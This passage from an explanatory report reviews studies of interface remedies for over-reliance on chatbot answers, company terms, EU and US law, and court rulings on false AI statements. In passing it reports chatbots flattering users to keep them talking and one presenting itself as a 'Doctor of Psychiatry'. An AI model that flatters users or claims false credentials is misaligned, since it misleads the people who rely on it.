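| With a disclaimer | 71% | 44% | 74% | 53% |
| Uncertain words highlighted | 52% | 38% | 80% | 58% |
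| Answer implied | 58% | 37% | 45% | 45% |

On the LSAT questions, the disclaimer worked as a remedy should, cutting the follow rate for wrong advice by 12 percentage points while the rate for right advice rose slightly, if it changed at all. On the jars, it lowered both rates by similar amounts. Bo and colleagues made 12 comparisons of the ratio of right to wrong advice followed, across remedies, tasks and definitions of following. Only the disclaimer on the LSAT produced a significant improvement. With that many comparisons, one significant result could easily be due to chance.

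If the effect is real, wording and placement may explain why this disclaimer worked and ChatGPT's notice didn't. The disclaimer came at the end of the answer, in the chatbot's voice, and told people what to do. This makes it similar to the first-person hedges described in the previous section, which reduced over-reliance. But the experiments on the disclaimer and the notice differed in too many other ways to show whether placement mattered.

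Disclaimers also did little in a larger study of whether people choose to check. Knor, Reiss and colleagues (2026), in *Determinants of Verification Behavior in Generative Search*, showed 1,417 people in Germany AI answers about the 2024 European elections, varying the disclaimer, the sources, the topic and whether the answer was true. Disclaimers did not significantly increase the share of answers people chose to verify, and highly credible sources reduced it. People mostly chose to verify what they already doubted. Knor and colleagues measured intentions, and people may check less often than they intend to.

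### Making people think first

Cognitive forcing is an interface step that makes people think before they can accept an answer. It comes from fields such as medicine, where examples include checklists and "diagnostic time-outs". *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) applied the idea to AI advice.

In one experiment, 199 online workers saw photographs of meals. For each meal, they had to pick the ingredient highest in carbohydrates, then choose a replacement with a similar flavour and fewer carbohydrates. A simulated AI suggested replacements and explained them with estimates of the carbohydrates saved and the similarity in flavour. On a quarter of the questions, it missed the main source of carbohydrates and suggested replacing another ingredient.

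There were three forcing designs:

- On demand: people saw the AI's suggestion only if they clicked a button.
- Update: people answered alone, then saw the suggestion and could change their answer.
- Wait: people saw a message that the AI was processing the image for 30 seconds before the suggestion appeared.

For comparison, other people saw the suggestion and explanation immediately. In some cases, they also saw the AI's confidence when it was unsure. Each person tried two designs, and some designs had no AI.

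When the AI was wrong, people who were immediately shown its suggestion followed its choice of ingredient 64% of the time, compared with 48% for people with a forcing design. The forcing design raised the share who found the right ingredient from 8% to 27%. People without the AI found it 49% of the time, so forcing recovered a little less than half of the accuracy lost to the AI's wrong suggestions.

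Across all questions, though, accuracy was almost the same with forcing (57%) as without it (56%). Since the AI was wrong on a quarter of the questions, these averages imply that forcing lowered accuracy on the others from about 72% to 67%. A 16-point drop in following wrong advice and a 5-point loss on right advice balance out when the AI is wrong about 24% of the time, which is close to the experiment's error rate. With a more accurate assistant, the same behaviour would have done more harm than good. (The 5 points are a rough estimate, because the averages have margins of error of their own.)

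The three designs did not differ significantly, so it is unclear whether a delay works as well as asking for a first answer.

The experiment offers only mixed evidence for its well-known finding that people dislike the designs that help them most. People rated the forcing designs as more complex (2.95 out of 5, compared with 2.64), but they did not find the task harder. Their wish to use the system frequently was only slightly lower (3.62 compared with 3.78), and that difference could be due to chance. Buçinca and colleagues base the claim mainly on correlations showing that people who liked and trusted the system more did worse when it was wrong. That may only mean that trusting people follow bad advice, as in the experiments on trust described earlier.

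Buçinca and colleagues also report that forcing mainly helped people who enjoy effortful thinking. When the AI was wrong, the share of these people who got both the ingredient and its replacement right rose from 2% to 11%. For everyone else it rose from 3% to 6%, which was not statistically significant. But the two groups improved almost equally at getting the ingredient right (from 8% to 29% and from 9% to 26%). The second group seems to have noticed the AI's mistake nearly as often, but had more trouble working out the best replacement.

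### Later tests of forcing

Later results have been less encouraging. *AI Watchdog* (2026), a paper on manipulative chatbots, cites an experiment with 373 participants in which three forcing designs failed to reduce how much AI recommendations influenced judgments of psychiatric patients' risk of violence. The failure was clearest among people who don't enjoy effortful thinking. In another study the paper cites, partial solutions, which leave some of the work to the user, reduced reliance on wrong answers compared with giving no explanation, but complete solutions reduced it more.

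The implied answers in Bo and colleagues' experiment were another kind of forcing, because people had to work out what the AI was recommending. In the jar task, people given implied answers followed helpful and unhelpful advice equally often, perhaps because many didn't finish the sum. All four groups first answered without the AI, which is itself a forcing step, so the experiment shows only what the other remedies add to that step.

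Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tested cognitive forcing on longer work in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*. They asked 214 people to review five writing projects, each with a plan and a draft by GPT-4o, and planted errors in three of the projects. Before the review, one group had to identify the assumptions behind the plan, another had to consider how the result would change if a step were different, a third did both, and a fourth did neither.

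According to the paper, the assumptions question was the most effective at reducing over-reliance. People who answered it accepted significantly fewer flawed drafts than people who answered the what-if question, but not significantly fewer than people who answered no question, which is the comparison that matters to a designer deciding whether to add one.

Ghosh and colleagues also ran a second analysis, which adjusts for differences between people and tasks, but they probably coded right and wrong judgments the wrong way round. All four groups come out in exactly the reverse of their original order, and so do the flawed and flawless projects. As reported, people who answered the assumptions question had less than half the odds of judging the work correctly, compared with people who had no question. If the coding is reversed, the assumptions question worked better than the main comparison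 suggests. Participants, however, rated the what-if question as more helpful.

### A button for checking

Liao and Sundar (2026), in *Chat but Verify*, tested whether a built-in way to verify answers can counter a persuasive chatbot. They told 477 people they were helping to test a new AI health assistant. Each person sent it one prompt from a list and received false information. One answer was that ginger can treat cancer more effectively than chemotherapy.

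The assistant's style was either high or low in conversational cues. Within each style, people were assigned to one of four versions:

- no way to verify the answer
- a small icon warning that the information might be incorrect
- a button they had to click before they could continue
- a button they could click if they wanted to

People found the more conversational assistant more credible. Liao and Sundar trace this to the negative machine heuristic, the belief that machines are mechanical and can't make subjective judgments or detect emotions. A conversational style made people less likely to apply that belief, and so less sceptical of false information.

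*Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (McVerry, 2026) reports that the icon alone did not restore users' scepticism. Trust fell only among people who clicked a button to verify. When clicking was optional, nearly half did so.

That is far more than the 1% of visits on which Google users clicked a link in an AI summary, but these people had one answer to consider and knew they were testing a product. Those who chose to click may also have been more suspicious from the start, or been habitual checkers like those Yazan (2026) found in *The Decision to Verify*. The compulsory button is better evidence because everyone had to click it.

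The experiment used only false answers, but designers also need to know how a check affects trust in correct ones. A reliable check should increase trust in correct answers and reduce trust in wrong ones. An unreliable check could do the opposite.

### When the AI declines to answer

An AI system can also abstain, or decline to answer, on some questions, ideally those it would probably get wrong. This keeps people from accepting those errors, but it may also change how they treat the answers the system does give.

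*The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which 455 people made eight personal finance decisions, such as choosing a credit card. Participants answered first, saw the AI's advice and could then change their answer. One group received advice on every decision, while the other saw "No advice available" on two of the first six. The researchers told this second group that the AI gave advice only when its input was likely to help. They then compared how often each group switched to the AI's recommendation on the last two decisions, when both received advice.

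Among people who rated their financial skills highly, abstention raised acceptance from 38.2% to 53.3%. Among everyone else, acceptance fell from 73.4% to 68.1%, a difference that could be due to chance. Because the second group was about three times as large, the two changes almost cancel out in the full sample.

Without abstention, the self-rated experts accepted less and less advice as the tasks went on. Abstention seems to have prevented that decline, but it did not make them keener on advice than they had been at the start. With abstention, they also reported less mental effort, which Wolczynski and colleagues offer as the explanation, though they estimate that this accounts for only about 2.3 percentage points of the increase in acceptance. The group without abstention may instead have tired of being contradicted, because on two decisions the AI recommended a different option whatever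 they had chosen. The researchers tested for this and found no sign of it.

The assistant in this experiment abstained at random, and its advice was always sound. The design isolates people's reactions to abstention, but it can't show whether they would also accept wrong answers more often. In a real product, they might do so and still make fewer errors overall. Suppose an assistant would get 100 of 1,000 questions wrong, and it declines to answer 150, including 60 of those 100. People who accept all 40 remaining wrong answers make fewer errors than people who accepted half of the original 100. However, the assistant also withholds 90 right answers.

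### Making a check cheaper than the task

A product can make checking easier instead of pushing people to check. Vasconcelos and colleagues' *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* describes people as weighing effort against benefits when they choose whether to accept an AI answer, study the explanation that comes with it or do the task alone. Studying the explanation is attractive only if it takes clearly less effort than the task. People can do an easy task themselves, and an explanation that is as hard as the task saves them no effort.

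In five studies with 731 people, Vasconcelos and colleagues tested whether explanations reduce over-reliance on AI, mostly using mazes. *AI Overreliance Is a Problem. Are Explanations a Solution?* (2023), from Stanford's AI research institute, HAI, describes the results. An AI suggested an exit, and an explanation showed the route to it. Turn-by-turn directions didn't reduce over-reliance at any level of difficulty, because following them took as much effort as solving the maze. Highlighting the route on the picture reduced it, especially in the hardest mazes, because people could see where a wrong route crossed a wall. It worked better when the highlight changed colour at the wall. In easy mazes, no explanation made a difference.

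A bonus for correct answers also reduced over-reliance. In another experiment, people could give up some of their pay for the AI's help, and they valued that help more when the maze was hard and the explanation was simple.

These results help explain why so many explanations fail. When a chatbot justifies a legal conclusion with five paragraphs of reasoning, the reader has to check those too. A link that opens a judgment at the relevant sentence is closer to the highlighted route. But a wrong route through a maze visibly crosses a wall, and most questions have no equivalent check. If a chatbot leaves out an important exception to a rule, nothing on the screen shows the omission. Vasconcelos told Stanford HAI that developers have few techniques that make an answer much easier to verify than to produce, and suggested that "maybe we need to build some".

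### Comparing the remedies

The table also includes first-person hedges and lists of sources, two remedies from the previous section. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, an experiment with 308 people, sources increased reliance on right answers and reduced it on wrong ones. Arrows show the change from the comparison group to the group with the remedy.

| Remedy | Effect on wrong answers | Effect on right answers | Cost to the user |
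|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT's standard notice (Kıyak and colleagues) | Not tested separately; no effect on advice-taking overall | Not tested separately | Almost none |
| Disclaimer in each answer (Bo and colleagues, LSAT) | Followed 56% → 44% | Followed 66% → 71% | Advice seemed less helpful |
| Highlighted uncertain words (Bo and colleagues, LSAT) | Followed 56% → 38% | Followed 66% → 52% | More time, lower confidence in the advice |
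| Implied answer (Bo and colleagues, LSAT) | Followed 56% → 37% | Followed 66% → 58% | Much more time |
| Click, first answer or delay (Buçinca and colleagues) | Followed 64% → 48% | Accuracy about 72% → 67% | A more complex system, up to 30 seconds per answer |
| Verification button (Liao and Sundar) | Less trust among people who clicked | Not tested | A click, and reading the result |
| Abstention (Wolczynski and colleagues) | Not tested | Accepted 38% → 53% by self-rated experts, 73% → 68% by others | Some questions go unanswered |
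| Explanation simpler than the task (Vasconcelos and colleagues) | Less over-reliance on hard tasks | Should be easier to confirm | Little, if the explanation is simple |
| First-person hedges (Kim and colleagues) | Agreed about 67% → 52% | Agreed about 95% → 98% | Less desire to use the system |
| Lists of sources (*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*) | Less reliance | More reliance | Time to open and read them |

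The most promising remedies give people a way to check an answer, or prompt them to check when they already have one. Remedies that only make an answer harder to use also tend to make people miss right answers. But no experiment has compared all of these remedies, and the percentages come from very different tasks, some involving jellybeans and others medicine.

Companies may also not want to add friction because it slows users down. With the 30-second delay, users of an assistant that is wrong 5% of the time would wait 50 minutes over 100 answers. If the delay cut the follow rate for wrong answers by 16 points, as forcing did in the meal experiment, it would prevent 0.8 accepted errors, or about one per hour of waiting. Users would notice every delay but seldom know which errors it had prevented, and a competitor's chatbot would answer at once.

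Telling users about uncertainty can also be unpopular. All three of Bo and colleagues' remedies made the advice seem less helpful. Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, found that people trusted AI search results less when the results showed how certain the system was, and that people with more trust clicked more and spent less time evaluating what they read. A company that measures success by trust or clicks would consider such a label a failure, even if it made users more accurate. A standing disclaimer costs almost nothing to add, slows nobody down and may have some legal value, which could explain why it is so common despite weak evidence that it works.

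These reasons might motivate a company, but they don't prove that any company has acted on them. There is also a commercial argument for reducing over-reliance. Microsoft's *Overreliance on AI Risk Identification and Mitigation Framework*, a guide for product teams, warns that over-reliance can lead to costly mistakes, loss of trust and "product abandonment". It recommends making errors easy to spot and answers easy to verify, and testing every remedy on users because many can backfire. The argument is probably strongest for software sold to businesses, which may trace an expensive mistake back to the product.

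## What do the law, the courts and company terms require?

Company terms make users responsible for checking answers. Courts have not always accepted this, and most of the duties legislators have placed on employers and AI companies do not concern wrong answers. A consumer harmed by following a chatbot's mistake therefore depends largely on ordinary liability law, which judges are only beginning to apply to AI.

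### What users agree to

The four companies behind the best-known chatbots all limit how far users may rely on the output. The table shows wording from their consumer terms of 2024 and 2025.

| Terms | What users agree to |
|---|---|
| OpenAI, December 2024 | "You must evaluate Output for accuracy and appropriateness for your use case" |
| Anthropic, 2025 | Not to rely on output "without independently confirming" its accuracy |
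| Google, May 2024 | Not to rely on its services for medical, legal, financial or other professional advice |
| Microsoft Copilot, October 2025 | "Don't rely on Copilot for important advice" |

Microsoft's terms for the consumer version of Copilot also described it as "for entertainment purposes only". The terms did not cover the version that Microsoft sells to businesses for their staff.

The notices on the screen are shorter than the terms. In 2025, the line below ChatGPT's text box was "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Check important info." Claude and Google's chatbot, Gemini, displayed similar reminders to double-check. ChatGPT's notice is more realistic than OpenAI's terms, because it limits checking to important information, while the terms, taken literally, require people to evaluate even trivial output before sharing it.

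Companies are unlikely to contact users who don't check answers. The terms matter mainly after something has gone wrong, when the company can argue that it told people not to rely on the answer. This makes the terms useful to the company in court even if such warnings do little to change behaviour, as the trial that tested ChatGPT's notice on medical students suggests.

### The EU's literacy duty

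The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, places duties on "providers", who develop AI systems and put them on the market, and "deployers", who use them. The definition of a deployer, as quoted by 9am.works, a site for freelancers, excludes anyone using AI in "a personal non-professional activity". An insurance company whose staff use a chatbot is therefore a deployer, while a customer at home who asks the same chatbot about a policy is not.

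Article 4 of the Act concerns AI literacy, the knowledge and skills a person needs to use AI systems and judge their output. Article 4 originally required providers and deployers to take measures to ensure a "sufficient level" of AI literacy among their staff, according to the European Commission's *AI Literacy*. In November 2025 the Commission proposed removing this duty from companies and asking governments to encourage training instead.

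The final law is a compromise. The amendments, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect in July 2026, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). Providers and deployers still have a duty, but it is now to "take measures to support the development of AI literacy". They don't have to guarantee any specific level of literacy in any individual, according to the text on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database. The Commission and national governments must support these efforts, and the Commission must publish practical examples of how to comply.

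The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which contains the amendments, gives two main reasons for weakening the literacy obligation. A strict duty would not suit every kind of company, and it would burden smaller ones in particular. The preamble still calls literacy a strategic priority "regardless of regulatory obligations and potential sanctions".

An employer can now probably comply by offering a sensible course, whether or not its staff learn much from it. This may do little practical harm, since there isn't much evidence that AI literacy training makes people better at rejecting wrong answers.

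Article 4 requires OpenAI to support the AI literacy of its staff and of others who operate its systems on its behalf, but not to teach anything to the people who use ChatGPT. 9am.works argues that a freelancer is a deployer even without employees. That seems right, but Article 4 concerns staff and people acting on the deployer's behalf, so it is hard to see whom a freelancer working alone would have to train.

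### Human oversight

Article 14 of the AI Act comes closest to regulating over-reliance. It requires providers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, interpret and override its output, and stop the system. They must also be able to remain aware of the tendency of "automatically relying or over-relying on the output", which the article calls automation bias.

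The maker must do most of this work, either by building oversight measures into the system or by specifying measures for the deployer to carry out. Article 26 requires deployers to assign the oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Once the law applies, an employer that bought a high-risk system and told an untrained temp to approve its decisions would be breaking it.

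Article 14 of the EU AI Act doesn't yet apply. The Digital Omnibus postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act, such as hiring, credit scoring and marking exams, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws. The amendments don't change the wording of Article 14, but they let the Commission limit it and other requirements for certain products whose safety laws already give at least equivalent protection. The Commission has until August 2027 to decide which products qualify.

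Ordinary chatbot answers mostly fall outside Article 14 because whether a system is high-risk depends largely on its intended purpose. Software sold to hospitals for diagnosing skin disease would probably be high-risk, but a general chatbot probably isn't, even when a doctor asks it the same question and gets the same answer. The amendments narrow the high-risk category a little further, since AI that only assists users or adds convenience no longer counts as a safety component of a product unless its failure would endanger health or safety.

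An employer that turns a general chatbot into a high-risk system, such as a tool for ranking job applicants, takes on the maker's duties. The original maker normally has to cooperate and hand over technical documentation, but it does not have to if it has clearly specified, for example in its terms, that its system is not to be changed into a high-risk one.

Even where Article 14 applies, awareness of automation bias may not prevent it. The students in Skitka's flight simulation knew that their computer aid could make mistakes but still followed most of its wrong instructions.

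Another part of the Act, Article 50, does apply to ordinary chatbots. Their makers must ensure that people know they are dealing with an AI system, unless this is obvious. The article doesn't require any warning about accuracy.

EU consumer law might eventually fill some of the gap. In 2025 the Commission consulted the public on a Digital Fairness Act, a planned law against manipulative design, such as subscriptions that are hard to cancel or apps built to keep people scrolling. The law could plausibly cover chatbots that flatter people to keep them talking. It is less clear whether it would cover a chatbot that gets a tax rule wrong in a confident tone, because nobody designed the error to exploit the user.

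### The customer who didn't double-check

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (February 2024), a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia considered whether a customer should have checked a chatbot's answer. Jake Moffatt had asked the chatbot on the airline's website about fares for travelling to his grandmother's funeral. It replied that customers could buy a ticket and claim the reduced bereavement fare within 90 days. The reply linked to another page of the site, where the airline said it did not give the discount after travel.

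Air Canada argued that Moffatt could have found the correct rule by following the link. It also suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, which the tribunal called a remarkable argument. The tribunal held that the airline was responsible for everything on its website, and that Air Canada had not explained why customers should have to check one part of the site against another. It found negligent misrepresentation and ordered the airline to pay about C$812, including C$651 in damages.

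Moffatt over-relied on the chatbot by the definitions used here, because the answer was wrong and a single click would have revealed the error. The tribunal still considered the reliance reasonable. It asked whether a customer could expect an airline to describe its own fares correctly, which is close to judging reliance by strategy rather than outcome, as described in the first section.

### The journalist who did

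In *Walters v. OpenAI*, by contrast, a Georgia court ruled for OpenAI in May 2025. Mark Walters, a radio host, had sued the company for defamation after ChatGPT falsely described him as a defendant accused of embezzling money from a gun-rights group. A journalist had asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit that had nothing to do with Walters. The journalist doubted the answer, soon confirmed that it was false and never published it.

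The judge ruled for OpenAI before trial, finding that a reasonable reader in the journalist's position would not have taken the answer as a statement of fact, partly because OpenAI warned users that ChatGPT could be wrong and partly because the chatbot had said during the conversation that it couldn't open the linked document. The judge also found that Walters had suffered no actual damage and had not shown that OpenAI was at fault.

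The disclaimers therefore counted against someone who had never agreed to them. That would be troubling if the journalist, the only person who read the false claim, had believed and spread it instead of checking it. Even without the disclaimers, the case would probably have failed on the other grounds.

The facts help reconcile the two decisions. Air Canada was describing its own fares, and a customer lost money by believing it. OpenAI offered a general tool with warnings, and nobody was misled. Neither decision binds other courts or settles what happens when a user believes and acts on a general chatbot's answer and is harmed.

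### A false summary in Munich

On 28 May 2026, in a case brought by a German publishing house and one of its businesses, a regional court in Munich held Google directly liable for false statements in the AI Overviews above its search results. When someone typed the publisher's name, Google's autocomplete suggested adding the German word for "scam". The overview for that search began with "Yes" and described the publisher as known for dubious business practices. According to PPC Land (2026), which published an English translation of the judgment, the court's order covers claims that one of the companies lured customers into "subscription traps" and changed its name to avoid identification.

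The AI had apparently confused the publisher with unrelated companies. According to the judgment in LG München I (2026), none of the linked pages connected them, and the article cited first didn't mention the claimants. A reader who opened that article could have found this out.

Google made exactly that point. Its lawyers argued that users could compare the overview with the linked pages, and knew that they needed to, because nobody should trust AI-generated information blindly. The judges accepted that this might be true but gave three reasons why it didn't help Google:

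- A company that makes a false statement is normally still liable if readers could have disproved it by further research. German courts already apply this rule to newspaper headlines, which many people read without turning to the article.
- The overview made sense on its own and contained no hint that it might be unreliable, so users had no particular reason to check it.
- If everyone had to open all the links anyway, the overview would lose much of the usefulness that Google claimed for it.

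Given the second reason, a prominent warning might have changed the result, because it could have made the overview look less like a firm statement. But the first reason would still apply, and a warning would strengthen the third.

The judges relied on earlier rulings about headlines rather than on data about AI summaries. Their view of readers fits Pew's finding that people rarely clicked the links in AI summaries, though rare clicks don't prove that people believed what they read.

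The court also treated the AI summary as Google's own statement. Search engines in Germany usually become liable for other people's content only after someone reports an obvious violation. The judges held that this protection didn't apply, because Google's AI had combined and evaluated the pages in new wording and added claims that none of them contained. They noted that Google could check its own summary against the source pages, whereas an ordinary search engine deals with millions of other people's websites. People also don't need AI summaries to use the internet, so stricter liability wouldn't cut anyone off from it.

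A further practical reason for holding Google liable was that the publisher would otherwise have had nobody to sue, since the websites had not made the false claims.

Vetrugno (2026) considers the falsehood ordinary but the theory of liability unusual in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*. Two features of the case limit how widely the theory applies. First, the publisher sought an order to stop the statements rather than damages, and German law doesn't require proof of fault for such an order. Second, the publisher had complained to Google twice, by email and then through an online form, and a similar overview still appeared eight days after the first complaint. The judges remarked that a duty to check a particular statement might arise only after such a notice, but they didn't have to decide this.

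The AI Act played almost no part. The judges observed that it only allows people to complain to a regulator and leaves their other legal rights intact. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that the amended Act also does not change the EU's separate liability rules for online intermediaries, which Google had tried to rely on.

The ruling isn't final. Google told Connor, a reporter for the German broadcaster DW, that it would appeal, and that the "vast majority" of its overviews provide accurate information. That claim is compatible with its argument in court but slightly weakens it, because the more often the overviews are right, the less reason users have to check each one.

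### A different reader in Berlin

Four days later, a Berlin court ruled for Google in a case about AI Overviews. A perfume maker had complained that the overviews named its brands while pointing people to cheaper imitations. SKW Schwarz's *When AI Answers Are No Longer Privileged* (2026), a law firm's comparison of the two rulings, explains that the Berlin judges found Google had not used the trademarks, because a reasonably observant user would understand that the overview drew on other websites and that Google doesn't sell perfume. Each statement in the overview had a link to a search result that supported it.

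The Berlin court assumed a noticeably more alert user than the Munich court did. But the overviews also differed: the Berlin one stayed close to its sources, while the Munich one contained a made-up connection. SKW Schwarz concludes that a provider is more likely to be liable the further an answer goes beyond its sources and the more it reads like an evaluation. If other courts agree, companies would have a reason to keep summaries close to the linked pages. This would also help users, because a claim is much easier to check when it appears on the linked page.

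### Lawsuits without an answer yet

American courts may soon have to decide similar questions. Robby Starbuck, who campaigns against corporate diversity programmes, is suing Google for defamation over false statements by its AI. Google failed to end the suit in July 2026, according to Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026). The decision only allows the case to continue.

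Public figures suing for defamation in the United States have to prove "actual malice", meaning that the defendant knew a statement was false or recklessly ignored the possibility. This is difficult when software wrote the statement. *Defamation by AI Hallucination* (Calvert, 2026) discusses Starbuck's "sensational" theory, in which a chatbot allegedly produced incriminating statements about its own maker, Google. A court would have good reason to be careful with such evidence, since a chatbot's account of what Google knew also needs to be checked.

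A Florida pastor's suit against OpenAI bears more directly on over-reliance because the pastor, unlike Walters, claims to have believed ChatGPT's answer and been harmed by it. According to Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice*, the pastor alleges that ChatGPT gave dangerous and inaccurate medical advice, often mixed with spiritual guidance. The pastor allegedly delayed seeking care and then suffered a massive pulmonary embolism, a blockage in the arteries of the lungs. No court has tested these allegations. OpenAI will presumably cite its terms and notices in its defence.

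Florida's attorney general sued OpenAI in June 2026 for deceptive trade practices, alleging that it promoted ChatGPT in ways that lead average consumers to believe it has clinical expertise and accuracy. If the state proves this, a warning not to rely on the answers may be a weaker defence, because the company would have encouraged the reliance it warned against.

### American chatbot laws

Few state bills on chatbots address wrong answers. Allmann (2026), in *AI Chatbots: Companionship & Minors*, a report for Virginia's Joint Commission on Technology and Science, counts around 100 chatbot bills in 34 states in 2026, of which 16 had become law by the end of July. Most aim to prevent emotional harm, such as dependence, delusions and self-harm.

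California's SB 243, passed in 2025, has become a model for several other states. It requires companies that run companion chatbots to have a protocol for preventing content that encourages suicide or self-harm. For minors, they must also disclose that the chatbot isn't human and suggest a break every three hours. These disclosures do little to reduce over-reliance, because someone who knows that a chatbot is a machine may still believe what it says about ibuprofen.

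Many of the bills restrict chatbots from presenting themselves as licensed medical professionals. In May 2026, Pennsylvania's medical board sued Character.AI, whose users talk to fictional characters, over a chatbot that introduced itself as a "Doctor of Psychiatry". A false credential gives people a bad reason not to check a chatbot's answers, and regulators can ban it without judging whether any particular answer was right.

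Many of the bills exempt customer-service chatbots and companies' internal tools. These exemptions make sense for laws about loneliness and self-harm, but they mean that such laws would not cover the chatbot that misled Moffatt or the one an office worker uses to draft a report.

Efforts to require accuracy notices by law have made less progress. A New York bill introduced in 2025, S934, would require companies to display a conspicuous warning that a generative AI system's output may be inaccurate. Most large chatbots already display such a notice, so the bill would mainly make a common practice mandatory.

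Congress had passed no chatbot law when Allmann's report appeared in August 2026. One pending bill, the CHATBOT Act, would ban advertising that implies a chatbot has a professional licence or that licensed professionals have vetted its output. Another, the KIDS Act, which had passed the House, would require chatbots to disclose that they aren't human and to give minors crisis resources and reminders to take breaks. A White House order discourages states from passing burdensome AI laws but makes an exception for child safety, which helps explain why so many state AI laws focus on minors.

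The federal government has promoted AI literacy without making it compulsory. An April 2025 executive order created a task force on AI education in schools. The Department of Labor's voluntary AI literacy framework of February 2026 includes evaluating AI output among the skills that training programmes should teach workers.

Laws about what chatbots may say could also conflict with the First Amendment's protection of free speech. Allmann notes an unresolved debate about whether chatbot output counts as speech and whether users have a right to receive it. The Munich judges considered a similar question and gave Google's free expression relatively little weight because the overview was produced by an algorithm and didn't express anyone's convictions.

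### The Virginia report

Allmann recommends that Virginia reintroduce chatbot legislation, based on six principles:

1. Reduce the most extreme harms, for adults as well as minors.
2. Regulate the design of chatbots, not the content of their answers.
3. Require transparency and accountability, to build up evidence and allow independent oversight.
4. Give users choice, with protective settings by default.
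5. Review the effects of the law after it passes.
6. Involve the communities it affects.

The second principle could matter most for over-reliance, although the report is about emotional harm. It would require companies to offer a default model with limited sycophancy (flattering and agreeing with the user) and without human-like features such as personal pronouns or simulated empathy. Users could still create an account and choose a warmer version. Chatbots would also display a permanent notice that they aren't human and remind all users to take a break every two hours.

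Some of these features affect whether people accept wrong answers. But the friendlier tone in Yazan's experiment seemed to raise agreement with right and wrong answers alike, so a colder default might make people doubt answers more without helping them tell right ones from wrong ones. Removing personal pronouns could even do harm, since the hedge that worked best in Kim and colleagues' experiment began with "I'm not sure".

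Allmann acknowledges little evidence that particular design features cause emotional harm in the general population. Allmann still favours acting now, arguing that voluntary commitments did little to prevent harm from social media and that companies hold most of the data. To make more data available, the report suggests requiring companies to report adverse incidents and user complaints. The proposed incident reports would mainly concern mental-health crises, so they would reveal little about people who followed wrong answers on other subjects.

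### Who has to act

The table groups these rules and rulings by who has to act. "Makers" includes companies that run a chatbot built on someone else's model.

| Rule or ruling | Who has to act | What they have to do | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company terms | Users | Check output, or not rely on it for important matters | Part of the contract |
| Court rules on citations | Users (lawyers and litigants) | Verify that cited authorities exist | In force in some courts |
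| AI Act, Article 4 | Employers, and makers for their own staff | Support AI literacy | In force, weakened in July 2026 |
| AI Act, Article 14 | Makers, with employers supplying trained overseers | Make human oversight of high-risk systems possible | Applies from December 2027 or August 2028 |
| Digital Fairness Act | Makers and online sellers | Avoid manipulative design | Commission consulted on it in 2025 |
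| *Moffatt* | Makers (here, the airline) | Compensate a customer for a wrong answer | Decided, not binding on other courts |
| *Walters* | Nobody | Claim failed, partly because of disclaimers | Decided, not binding on other courts |
| Munich ruling | Makers | Stop spreading false statements | Google said it would appeal |
| Berlin ruling | Nobody | Trademark claim failed | Decided in June 2026 |
| California SB 243 and similar laws | Makers | Disclose that the chatbot isn't human, respond to crises | In force in California |
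| New York S934 | Makers | Warn that output may be inaccurate | Introduced in 2025 |
| Federal AI literacy measures | Schools and training programmes, for the benefit of users | Teach people to use and evaluate AI | Voluntary |
| Virginia report | Makers | Change default designs and report incidents | Recommendation |

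## Should policy change the users or the products?

Proposals for reducing over-reliance on AI fall into four broad groups: teaching people to check answers, redesigning the products, changing the workplaces and classrooms where people use them, and making the answers more accurate. Most of the debate is over whether to teach people or redesign products, but a government could do both.

### Teaching users

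Education ministries have mostly backed teaching students about AI. On 30 November 2026, China's ministry released an AI literacy framework for schools, with 12 indicators covering values, knowledge, skills and thinking. Global Times' *China's Ministry of Education releases AI literacy framework* (2026) lists independent thinking among its aims. Local authorities must consider AI literacy when they assess students and the quality of education. According to Xinhua's *China incorporates students' AI literacy into education quality assessment* (2026), an official cautioned them against making AI literacy another thing for students to cram for.

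England is making AI a GCSE subject, one of the qualifications that pupils usually take at 16, and the plans are expected to include lessons on spotting misinformation (Woollacott, 2026, *AI to become GCSE subject under national curriculum overhaul*). Singapore is starting with teachers, who must complete three AI modules by 2027 (Tushara, 2026, *All primary, secondary and JC teachers to complete compulsory AI modules*).

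AI companies also favour teaching users. Sundar Pichai, head of Google's parent company, Alphabet, told the BBC in November 2025 that people should not blindly trust AI and "have to learn to use these tools for what they're good at" (*Don't blindly trust what AI tells you, says Google's Sundar Pichai*). Anthropic's AI Fluency Index likewise treats checking facts and questioning the chatbot as user skills.

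The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank in Washington, takes a similar position on child safety. Ambrose (2026), in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, recommends digital literacy and parental controls, and calls warning labels "mostly ineffective". Ambrose expects people to click through them as they do cookie banners, which fits the weak results for ChatGPT's standard notice. But ITIF also wants standards for chatbots that offer professional services such as therapy.

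A good argument for teaching users is that only they know what an answer is for. A chatbot that gives the dose of a medicine often can't tell whether the person is writing a crime novel or about to treat a child. What users learn also carries over from one product to the next, including products from companies that a country's regulators can't reach.

Enthusiasm for AI literacy lessons exceeds the evidence that they work. As an earlier section showed, lessons have improved what people know about AI more clearly than what they do with its answers. Much depends on what schools teach. *Schools are starting to teach AI literacy* (Gecker and Bynum, 2026) describes a training session for teachers in Charleston, South Carolina, in which the instructor asked an AI tool for a map of the world. The map labelled Mali "Mail" and put a country called "Africa" where Libya should be. The instructor recommended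 the demonstration to anyone who wants to keep children from trusting these tools too much.

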